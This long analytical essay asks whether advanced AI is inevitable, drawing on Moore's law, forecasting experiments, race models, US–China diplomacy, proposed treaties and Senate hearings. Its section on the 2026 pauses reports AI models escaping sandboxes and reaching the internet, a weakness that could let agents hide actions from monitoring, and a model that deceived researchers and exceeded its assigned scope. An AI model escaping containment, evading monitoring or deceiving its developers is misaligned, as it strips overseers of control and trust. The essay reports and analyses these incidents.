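Computer chip companies deliberately turned a forecast into a plan. In April 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chips had been doubling about every year. He predicted that this would continue for ten years, taking the number from about 60 to 65,000. In 1975 he changed the expected rate to a doubling every two years, and for decades the industry stayed fairly close to that rate, now called Moore's law.

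In 1992 the American Semiconductor Industry Association brought chipmakers, their suppliers and researchers together to write a roadmap. It set out what each new generation of chips would require over the next fifteen years, and when. Other countries' industries joined in 1998, and the last edition appeared in 2016. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals and measuring tools at the same time, and no supplier wants to finish its part years before the others. The roadmap gave them a shared date to aim for. In this respect they were in an assurance game, where each company gained by acting only if the others acted too.

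Moore said his law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep to it. Some even treated the dates in the industry's roadmap as targets to beat. In the 1994 roadmap, chips with features 130 nanometres wide were due in 2004, but manufacturers were selling them by 2001.

But Moore's trend had already lasted about thirty years when the first roadmap appeared. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that smaller transistors could also be faster and use less power. Each round of shrinking therefore gave customers a better product and the maker money for the next round. Steady improvement isn't unique to chips either. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) studied 62 technologies, many of them ordinary chemicals, and found that costs often fell at a roughly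 exponential rate, even though most of those industries had nothing like the chipmakers' roadmap.

A widely agreed forecast could also fail because of physical limits. The 2001 roadmap predicted that processors would run at more than 10 gigahertz by 2010, but speeds levelled off at 3 or 4 gigahertz because faster chips got too hot.

Improving the chips still took a growing research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Companies paid for those researchers because they expected customers to want better chips and rivals to supply them. The roadmap probably helped suppliers keep pace with one another and may have sped up progress, but there is no chip industry without a roadmap to compare it with.

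### What the experiments found

Experimenters can test the effect of a forecast by giving similar people different forecasts, a comparison that history doesn't allow. The psychologists Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost did this in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002). Shortly before the American presidential election of 2000, they gave 288 people questionnaires with different predictions about whether George W. Bush or Al Gore would win. Democrats and Republicans rated each man's presidency as more desirable when they read that he was more likely to win, even if he was the other party's candidate. People who supported neither party did not show this effect.

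A second study asked 203 students about a coming change in tuition fees and found a similar pattern when the change was big enough to matter to them. In both studies, people viewed an outcome more favorably when they expected it. But the studies measured only opinions, and a person who comes to see a Bush presidency as slightly less bad may still vote for Gore.

Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons found a limit to this effect in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012). In one experiment, people read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. Some then read that the lower limits would definitely take effect, and others that they probably would but officials could still vote them down. Compared with a control group, people who read that the limits were certain liked them more, and people who read that they might be voted down liked them less. The other experiment,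 on a ban on using phones while driving, gave a similar result.

So a small remaining chance of escape reversed people's reaction. If this applies to AI, people might accept the change when told "AI is certain to take over your job" but fight it when told "AI will very probably take over your job." Likewise, people may most resent a law restricting AI when it is almost but not quite certain to pass. But the experiments tested minor limits on people's own freedom, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds for a change as large and vague as advanced AI.

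In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Laurin studied three real changes just before and just after they took effect. San Franciscans became more favourable to a ban on the sale of plastic water bottles once it was in force. Smokers in Ontario recalled doing about 15% of their smoking in certain places when asked before the province banned it there, and about 8% when asked just afterwards. Americans viewed Donald Trump's presidency more positively soon after his inauguration in January 2017 than just before it.

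These changes were already close to certain before they took effect, so certainty alone doesn't explain the shift. People seem to adapt more once they have to live with something. If so, an AI system's arrival in their office would persuade them more than a speech about its inevitability. Laurin could not assign the dates at random, so other events in the same few days might explain part of any one result, though it would be a coincidence if they did so in all three.

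Predictions can also affect behaviour without changing what people want. Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes tested this in *Projecting Confidence* (2020). They first showed a national sample of more than 4,000 Americans forecasts of an imaginary election. A modest lead in votes can mean a very high probability of winning, and people who saw the probability were more confident about the result than those who saw only the expected vote share.

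In a second experiment, participants played an election game for money. Voting cost them a little, and they lost more if their side was defeated. They voted less often when the forecast gave one side a very high probability of winning, while forecasts of vote share had no clear effect. Not voting can be sensible, because one vote rarely matters in a lopsided election. But if enough people on the losing side don't vote, the forecast becomes more accurate than it would otherwise have been. People who want to restrict AI could likewise give up without changing their minds, and an opinion poll would miss this unless it included a question about what they planned to do.

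As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a survey experiment from 2025 or 2026 that tells some people AI is inevitable and others that its course is open, then compares their support for regulation. Ordinary polls can't show whether the claim changes that support, because people who already oppose regulation may be quicker to call AI inevitable. Existing experiments give conflicting evidence about how people would react. They might warm to AI, resist it harder or stop trying to influence it. A useful study would tell some people that AI's course is certain, others that it is very likely and others that it is undecided, and would give them all a chance to act, such as by writing to a representative.

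### From voters to companies and governments

Most people in these experiments had almost no influence over the outcome. A driver who learns to like a lower speed limit saves himself some pointless annoyance. But McNamara could decide how many missiles to request, and the head of a frontier developer can decide whether to train a model. Such leaders help determine whether the forecast comes true, so accepting it too easily does much more harm.

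Organisations also have interests and procedures that individuals lack. The Air Force, which could cite more Soviet missiles as a reason to build more American ones, kept its high estimates when other agencies lowered theirs. Psychologists can't reproduce such interests in questionnaire studies of students. Organisations can also employ people to check their beliefs. American intelligence agencies could record disagreements in footnotes and had outside experts to question their conclusions, but these checks didn't correct the missile forecasts until satellites supplied better evidence.

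Political leaders share some of the public's decision-making biases. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel the same kinds of choices as citizens. The politicians were more inclined than the citizens to keep an existing policy and to put more money into a failing one. This makes it plausible that politicians also rationalise what they think is coming, but the study did not test that.

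A company's response to a forecast depends more on what it expects to earn. Chipmakers had reason to follow Moore's law whether or not they liked it, because late chips sold badly. Their roadmap is better evidence about companies than any of the experiments, because real firms spent money to meet its dates. But nearly all of them wanted to make the product it covered, so the roadmap can't show whether a company that would rather not build a dangerous technology will build it after hearing that its rivals certainly will.

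The experiments probably apply best to people inside and around these organisations, who often have as little control as the drivers did. An engineer who expects the project to go ahead without her may come to see it more favourably, or she may still have doubts but see no point in raising them. Her managers would have trouble telling which had happened, because she keeps working either way.

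## Is the development of advanced AI inevitable?

Statements about whether advanced AI is inevitable are poor evidence, because making them can affect the outcome. Better evidence is how many organisations can build advanced AI, what they need to build it, what they would gain from it, and what they did in 2026 when they had reasons to stop.

"Advanced AI" here means roughly what *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025) calls AGI, a system that matches the smartest people in nearly every field, can pursue a goal for more than a month, runs at least five times as fast as a person, and is cheap and easy to copy. By most accounts, today's best systems meet some of these conditions but not all.

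### Few builders, with others close behind

Very few organisations can build the most capable models. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) estimates that about five companies are in the race, perhaps only two and at most a dozen. He estimates that they depend on only hundreds of elite engineers and data scientists.

The companies also depend on the same few suppliers. By most estimates, TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on these chips. A government that wanted to slow AI down would therefore have few factories to monitor.

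Training is expensive, though developers rarely publish the cost. Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2024 that training runs costing about $1 billion were under way. Those figures are old, but the sums companies now raise suggest that costs have kept growing. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Ferguson puts the industry's investment over the next five years at up to $9 trillion and doubts whether capital markets can supply that much.

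All this counts against inevitability, since a project this large is hard to hide. Local opposition can already slow it down. Ferguson cites a count of at least 48 American data-centre projects, worth $156 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in 2025. But the investment also makes development harder to stop, because investors who have put in so much money will want the companies to carry on.

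The small gaps between competitors support the case for inevitability. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that America's frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He was explaining how much a delay would hurt his company, so he had a reason to stress how close the others were. But Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, also found a small gap between open-weight and closed models. In May 2026 it estimated that open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January.

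If one leading company closed tomorrow, others would probably match its last model within a few months, so each company is highly replaceable. But this lag measures how fast others can match a model that already exists. They can study its answers, hire people who worked on it, and avoid ideas that failed. If all the leaders stopped, the followers would have to make the next advances themselves, and nobody knows how much longer that would take. A four-month lag is therefore strong evidence that a capability will spread once somebody has it, but much weaker evidence that somebody will develop the next one.

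### Does a country that abstains fall behind?

The usual argument for racing is that a country that holds back will end up at the mercy of one that didn't. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, split this argument into four claims in early 2025:

1. Some possible AI would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as enough of a lead for "complete world domination".
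2. It would be good for the United States to get it first.
3. The United States can build it soon enough to justify the cost.
4. Racing is still America's best option once other countries have reacted.

Advocates usually defend the fourth claim and assume the others. Mateusz doubts the third, partly because America failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents. Those wars show that a stronger country can't always run a weaker one. They are weaker evidence about whether it could win a war between states or make threats that work. A government may also race for much less than world domination. Sweden, for example, built its railways because it feared being weaker than its neighbours.

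In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2022) questions whether racing is in anyone's interest. She compares three two-player games in which a player who builds loses 1 point. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone also takes 10 points from the other. In what she calls a suicide race, both players lose 10 points if anybody builds. The third game has a 50% chance of being a suicide race and is otherwise an ordinary arms race. The table gives one player's average result.

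| Game | Neither builds | Only you build | Only your rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| 50% chance of disaster | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

In the arms race, a player's best choice is to build regardless of what its rival does. In the suicide race it is never to build, and in the third game it is to do the same as the rival. Grace concludes that it is far from obvious that AI is an arms race, because the winner may gain nothing from a system it can't control.

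Her own numbers support restraint less than they appear to. If the chance of disaster is below 45%, the third game turns back into an arms race, and she reports that the median AI researcher in surveys put the chance that AI destroys humanity at only 5% to 10%. But she admits that she made up the payoffs, and she sets extinction as no worse than losing everything to a rival. If extinction is ten times worse, building alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%, which is within the researchers' range.

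The case where the rival is already building matters even more. On Grace's numbers, joining in is then the better choice until the risk reaches 90%, however bad extinction is, because her model assumes a second builder adds no danger. But if extinction is ten times worse than defeat and joining raises the risk from 50% to 55%, for example by making both sides hurry, staying out is better. The disagreement is therefore partly about how likely a disaster is and partly about how much each extra builder raises that likelihood.

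Grace also built a model in which players divide their effort between speed and safety. In one example, uncontrolled AI has only a 7% chance of destroying the world, and the rival puts all its effort into speed. A player who works entirely on safety has no chance of finishing first, but this is still the player's best choice because half of that work also makes the rival's system safer. If the rival ignores the research, most of the benefit disappears.

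In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that companies may be racing to build AI even though racing isn't good for them. She is answering the many people who find it hard to believe that AI development isn't a race when companies are so obviously racing. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A city has no reason to want a bigger horse just because another city has pulled one in. Similarly, the companies' speed shows what they believe about their incentives, and those beliefs may be wrong.

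Scott Alexander argues from the opposite assumption, that AI will be an ordinary technology, in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (Astral Codex Ten). Being first to develop electricity, cars or computers made some inventors rich but hardly changed the balance of power between countries, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, where being two years behind means having slightly worse equipment.

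He allows one exception, a "fast takeoff" in which AI improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes overwhelming. But he thinks nobody would have time to make such a system safe, so winning that race wouldn't help. He accuses people who want to race of treating AI as an ordinary technology when someone raises its dangers and as an extraordinary one when someone suggests slowing down.

That is a fair criticism of many speeches, but there is a middle case in which AI speeds up research enough to give its owner a large military lead over a few years, while leaving time to test each version. His examples also show only that being late does little harm. Countries that went without modern industry for several generations in the nineteenth century often ended up as colonies. A country that waits two years can probably catch up, but one that gives up advanced AI for good, while others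 keep it, takes a much larger risk. Supporters of racing often use the same argument against both a pause and permanent abstention, though it is weaker against a pause.

### The case against slowing down alone

Carl Shulman, who worked on one of the first models of an AI race, makes a more careful case in the comments under Sharpe's article. He thinks America's lead is valuable because it would let the country stop at the dangerous moment to check its systems, which it couldn't do with a rival right behind it. If America slows down early and alone, it uses up the lead before a pause would do the most good. He sees AI in the same way as nuclear weapons, where he supports agreements to cut arsenals but wouldn't want NATO to destroy all its weapons first.

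Another commenter, Larks, replied that a pause by one country could play out in three other ways. The other country might get so far ahead that it has time to be careful. It might feel less hurried and pause too. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling in its chips. Larks suggested imagining the benefits if China credibly paused on its own, then asking how many of them would also follow from an American pause. Shulman accepted that all three were possible and that the third was partly true, but still expected the gap to close.

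Shulman's argument is the best reason to keep developing advanced AI, and it does not rely on AI being inevitable. It supports staying ahead until there is an agreement, which he says could delay advanced AI. It also depends on the leader stopping when the time comes, because a company or government that always finds a reason to use its lead for something else gets the danger without the benefit.

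Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, doubts that there is a coordination problem. In the same discussion, he argues that each developer already weighs most of the costs and benefits, because a disaster would kill the people who caused it, while higher incomes and new medicines would benefit nearly everyone. He thinks that if developers move at different speeds, it is mainly because they disagree about the risk.

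Disagreement about risk surely explains part of what companies do. But developers who share a danger may still not weigh the harm to everyone else. A founder who accepts a 10% chance of death for a fortune imposes the same chance on eight billion people who won't get the fortune. Barnett's view is also hard to reconcile with his company's claim that full automation is inevitable, because if developers choose their speed by comparing risks and benefits, strong evidence of danger could persuade them all to stop.

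### What China is pursuing

Much of the American case depends on the belief that China would race no matter what America did. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI before China. Mateusz notes that the commission's report cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking a decisive advantage through AGI. He found that China's leaders treated AI as one priority among many and were mostly interested in particular applications.

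China's later plans support this reading. In August 2025 its government published an "AI Plus" policy that set targets for using AI across the economy, including more than 70% take-up of AI devices and agents by 2027. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping urged countries to use open-source AI and said its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Giving models away suits a country that is slightly behind because it attracts users and makes the leaders' products less profitable.

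Chinese companies are more ambitious than the government's plans suggest. DeepSeek has long said it wants to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that superintelligence was his company's eventual goal. The government also wants the best chips. On 16 November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in third countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's commerce ministry was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

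China is trying to stay close to the frontier, and it could probably turn its companies' work into a national project quickly. There is little public evidence that it has begun a secret race for world domination, though such a race could be hidden, as the Soviet biological weapons programme was. But an American crash programme would give China a reason to start racing if it hasn't already.

### The pauses of 2026

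In 2026, the two leading American developers each slowed down at least once. In August, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that it did so after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where developers test a system. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused training of models for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

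OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. This time the company stopped both training its most capable systems and using them internally. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it restarted on 1 October. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found ways out of their sandboxes and onto the live internet, and OpenAI says it then closed those routes. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the offline environment the company built for the work.

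Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review by two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked this. OpenAI also published its post about the restart three weeks after training resumed, which would be far too late for a rival that had agreed to stop for as long as OpenAI did.

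In late September OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said, more mildly, that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". The company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, so customers waited a few weeks longer for a new model (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

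Anthropic's pause is better evidence of deliberate restraint, because no accident forced it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, so investor pressure didn't make restraint impossible.

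Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's smaller research projects were continuing during the delay and would make up for some of the lost time, UA.News reports. The company moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and more than a hundred other employees were due to follow. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. The delay was still in force in early December.

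These episodes show that competition leaves a leading company some room to slow down, though so far not much. The pauses lasted between eleven days and several weeks, and OpenAI released its new model during Anthropic's delay. In the earlier example of five developers, a six-week stop by one of them delays the average arrival by about eight days, while a stop by all five together delays it by the full six weeks.

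A long halt by every developer would be much harder than a short pause. A company that stops for six weeks can keep its staff, customers and competitive position, and can start again whenever it likes. Under an agreement to stop for ten years, it would lose most of its income from new models and would have to trust the other developers not to cheat. The pauses of 2026 don't show whether companies would accept that.

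### Brakes and hotlines

A company can slow its own AI development, but only governments could make every company stop, and the American government has mostly refused to try. According to Ferguson, the White House asked Congress in March 2026 not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. In June, President Trump signed an order that asks some companies to submit new models for review 30 days before release but does not require them to do so.

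In September Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) uses the White House's name for the talks. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) shows that, apart from that term, the two governments' statements differ little. Both promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The next day Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

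By November the plans were slightly more specific. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. China's official news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi wanted to ensure that AI "remains under human control". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader safety agreement, but the phrase "minimum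 guardrails" is too vague to hold either country to a commitment.

On the same day, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that America opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, but he also said it had "some bad elements" and needed careful management. The new American chip restrictions also took effect that day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

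The talks make a joint halt slightly more feasible, because governments that compare testing methods and report accidents to each other are building some of what they would need to check an agreement. But neither government has offered to limit what its companies train, and America's restrictions on chips are meant to slow China while American companies carry on. So although the two countries can discuss the dangers of AI, there is no evidence that they are close to stopping its development.

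### A treaty to stop

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned about superintelligence, sets out what stopping would involve. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, about a twentieth of most estimates for GPT-4. Members would have to register any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, a leading Nvidia chip of 2023, and let inspectors monitor their use. People could keep using existing AI systems.

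A limit on computation gets weaker as methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third every year. After three years, a run of the permitted size would achieve what once took 27 times as much. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer. This ban is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, which inspectors can count, because a researcher can test an idea on a few machines or work it out on paper. Other countries would have detected a hydrogen bomb test that broke Fermi and Rabi's pledge, but a training run gives off no comparable signal.

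The United States has been able to restrict China's supply of advanced chips because so few companies make them. Yet Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries' data centres, which is why the US government tightened its rules in November 2026. A treaty would also have to cover those data centres and the millions of chips that companies have already bought.

The institute admits that governments don't yet have the will to sign such a treaty. Shulman thinks America and China could each stop their own companies if convinced that AI might overthrow their governments, but that each would need to be far more certain of this to hold back while the other was competing. Grace adds that if only fear of China keeps America from slowing down, China is in a good position to propose that both slow down. Sharpe doesn't think a full pause is feasible yet. He suggests that countries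 first agree which warning signs would justify one, so that they don't have to start negotiating during an emergency.

### Four answers

For advanced AI, the four questions have quite different answers.

If advanced AI is technically possible, it is more likely than not that someone will build it, but it isn't certain. Someone who expects governments to remain divided can reasonably put the chance close to 100%, because the gains look enormous, several companies are within months of each other, and no substitute could do everything a general system might. Someone who thinks a frightening accident would persuade governments to act together can reasonably put it much lower, since a joint halt could interrupt the supply of chips. Because so much of that supply depends on a few factories, it is hard to defend the view that nothing could stop development, but it is equally hard to argue that a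 single company or country could prevent it by abstaining.

It is much less certain when advanced AI will arrive than whether it will. One company's pause may delay it by days, but a shortage of chips, electricity or money could delay it by years, and so could a treaty that eventually failed. Even a two-year delay would matter to people waiting for a safeguard, a treaty or a cure, though Grace thinks people who worry about AI often treat temporary delays as worthless.

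The form advanced AI will take is also undecided, though commercial pressure favours the independent agents that the Mechanize founders expect. Sharpe supports a proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who would let developers build systems that are autonomous, general or highly intelligent, and perhaps any two of these, but not all three. Most large developers are already trying to combine all three, so the proposal would probably require regulation. Smaller choices are easier to change. OpenAI decided within two weeks to train its most capable models without internet access, and it still released a new one in November.

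Of the open questions about advanced AI, who will develop it currently has the fewest possible answers. A handful of American companies are ahead, and Chinese companies are the most likely to overtake them. The order of the leaders could change within a few months. If the United States alone stopped development for more than a year, a Chinese company would probably take the lead, unless it had depended on American models and chips to keep up. A new company has little chance of joining the leaders without billions of dollars and a place in the queue for TSMC's chips.

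## Has talk of inevitability shaped how AI is built and governed?

Developers and governments had some room to slow AI down in 2026 but used little of it. One possible reason is that people have told them for years that slowing down is pointless. Showing this would require tracing the claim from a speech or essay to a decision, then asking whether the decision would have been the same without the claim. Researchers have studied the speeches and essays closely but know much less about the decisions.

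### Why Anthropic builds

Like OpenAI's founders, the people who started Anthropic in 2021 thought AI was dangerous and decided to build it. Amodei (2026) gives their reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks staying out would either deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but that rushing would be irresponsible.

Amodei's argument avoids the tension in OpenAI's 2023 statement, which gave the benefits of superintelligence as a reason to build it while also claiming that it would arrive anyway. In his version, either nobody builds AI and people lose the benefits, or somebody worse builds it. That is a reason for someone in a democracy to build AI, but OpenAI and Google were already doing so in 2021, so Anthropic needed a further reason to join them.

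Amodei's further reason is that a careful company can change how the others behave, which he calls a "race to the top". He returned to the subject in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster. He thinks the odds depend on how developers build it, and that their approach matters enormously when many of them can do so. So he takes it as given that others will build AI, but his case for Anthropic assumes that the form it takes is not yet settled.

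*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Amodei's example of how this works. When a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Thezvi likes the idea but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes others to race too, and that a company could set the same example from second place.

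Some evidence supports Amodei's side. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. But the British government had also been asking companies for such policies, so Anthropic's example was not the only reason for them.

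Anthropic then weakened the policy that others had followed. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This is the clearest case of a developer writing its beliefs about rivals into its own rules. Suppose three developers adopt the same rule, are within three months of each other, and all conclude that their next system is unsafe. None has a significant lead, so none is bound to pause, even though all three would be safer if they all paused. By making the change, Anthropic also told its rivals not to count on it to stop first.

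It is harder to show that talk of inevitability caused the change. A month earlier, in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei had written that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", but Anthropic had probably already been working on the policy by then. The essay and the policy could also both reflect the fact that other companies were close behind. The new policy removed an obligation to pause, but Anthropic could still choose to do so, and it delayed its next model that November.

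### A contest between states

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing yet. They argued that it makes cooperation and open debate harder and might start a real race, in which developers would be tempted to cut corners on safety. They did not claim to have found a case of this happening.

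American officials took up the language anyway. In 2024 a commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like" programme, and in July 2025 the White House called its AI plan *Winning the Race*.

The most ambitious proposal of this kind was the "Superintelligence Strategy", published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety advocate; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, which had just won a large defence contract. The paper proposed a version of nuclear deterrence. If one country tried to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. Each country would know this in advance and so would have less reason to try.

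In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Anton Leicht objected to the plan's assumption that security agencies would soon take a leading part in AI whatever anyone wanted. He uses "securitisation" to mean moving decisions about a technology from companies and civilian officials to the national security establishment. The Manhattan Project is at one end of his scale, and the internet is near the other.

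Leicht thought the evidence at the time pointed the other way. American defence contracts for AI were small, and he saw no sign of the Pentagon hiring leading researchers or buying chips on a large scale. When Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private plan to build computing power for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian uses. The Chinese government was much less involved with its AI companies than with its military contractors. Private investors were already funding AI development, so governments had less reason to take it over than they had with the atomic bomb, which might not have been built without public money.

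He then described how the forecast could come true anyway. Leading AI companies gain from it, because a new competitor would struggle to match their government contacts and secure facilities. Defence contractors gain too. Safety advocates may find that Republicans will regulate a strategic weapon but not a commercial product. Other people in AI policy hear these confident predictions and recast their own proposals in terms of security to avoid being left out. Money and draft laws follow, and eventually the predicted shift happens without anyone having debated whether it was a good idea. He joked, "Quick, rename the safety institute!", a month after Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

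The mechanism is plausible, and Leicht acknowledges that he might be wrong about how much military value AI has. His weakest point is the list of people who would gain, because a defence contractor who predicts more defence spending has a motive to exaggerate but may still be right. Hendrycks and his co-authors could also reply that a government surprised by a rival's superintelligence would react far more dangerously than one that had planned for it.

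Later events don't clearly support either side. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this pushed the Trump administration into "an unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper". The government did become more involved, as the forecasters had expected, but it seems to have been reacting to what a model could do. Leicht had allowed for this, since he thought an outside shock could overcome the barriers he described. Years of talk about security may have affected how officials responded, but nobody has shown that it did.

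### The genie in the Senate

Hearings are a good place to look for influence because people who make claims of inevitability speak directly to lawmakers there. Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one witnesses testified over about 15 hours.

Leach first recorded each witness's employer and the interest they represented. She then grouped the testimony by theme, working with statements of usually about three lines rather than single words or sentences. As she worked, she wrote memos on the ideas about AI that participants shared. She found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators accepted: AI will bring enormous benefits, AI is inevitable, and American companies must lead it for the sake of American values.

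Her main example of the second idea is William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, who told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". He said that AI algorithms were widely published and that anyone could send AI software around the world at the press of a button. Senator Cory Booker likewise said that "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle".

Leach presents this as an industry idea that senators took up. But Booker didn't get it from Dally's testimony, because he said it at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally testified at the third, that September. Booker may have got it from other people in the industry or from the newspapers.

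Dally was also partly right, since nobody can recall published weights. But he left out the chips that developers need to train the next model. His own company sells those chips, and they have to be physically shipped.

The most important statement in the study came from Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair. At the second hearing, he mentioned experts' calls for a pause in AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the field to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Leach concludes that the logic of inevitability led Blumenthal to think Congress would not slow AI or meaningfully shape it.

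That goes further than the evidence. Blumenthal justified his forecast by pointing to companies' rush to profit from AI, which he could see for himself. He also kept working on regulation. In September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that would require developers of advanced AI to get a licence from an independent body. He seems to have thought a pause unlikely and rules still worth having. Congress did not pass the framework, but a hearing transcript can't show whether that was because of fatalism, lobbying or ordinary gridlock.

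Leach also says that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Her appendix classifies eight of the 21 only as industry and five more as partly or formerly industry. Some of those five criticised the companies, including William Saunders, who had left OpenAI. Leach illustrates each theme with representative quotations but doesn't count how often it came up, so her study can't show whether industry witnesses called AI inevitable more often than the others.

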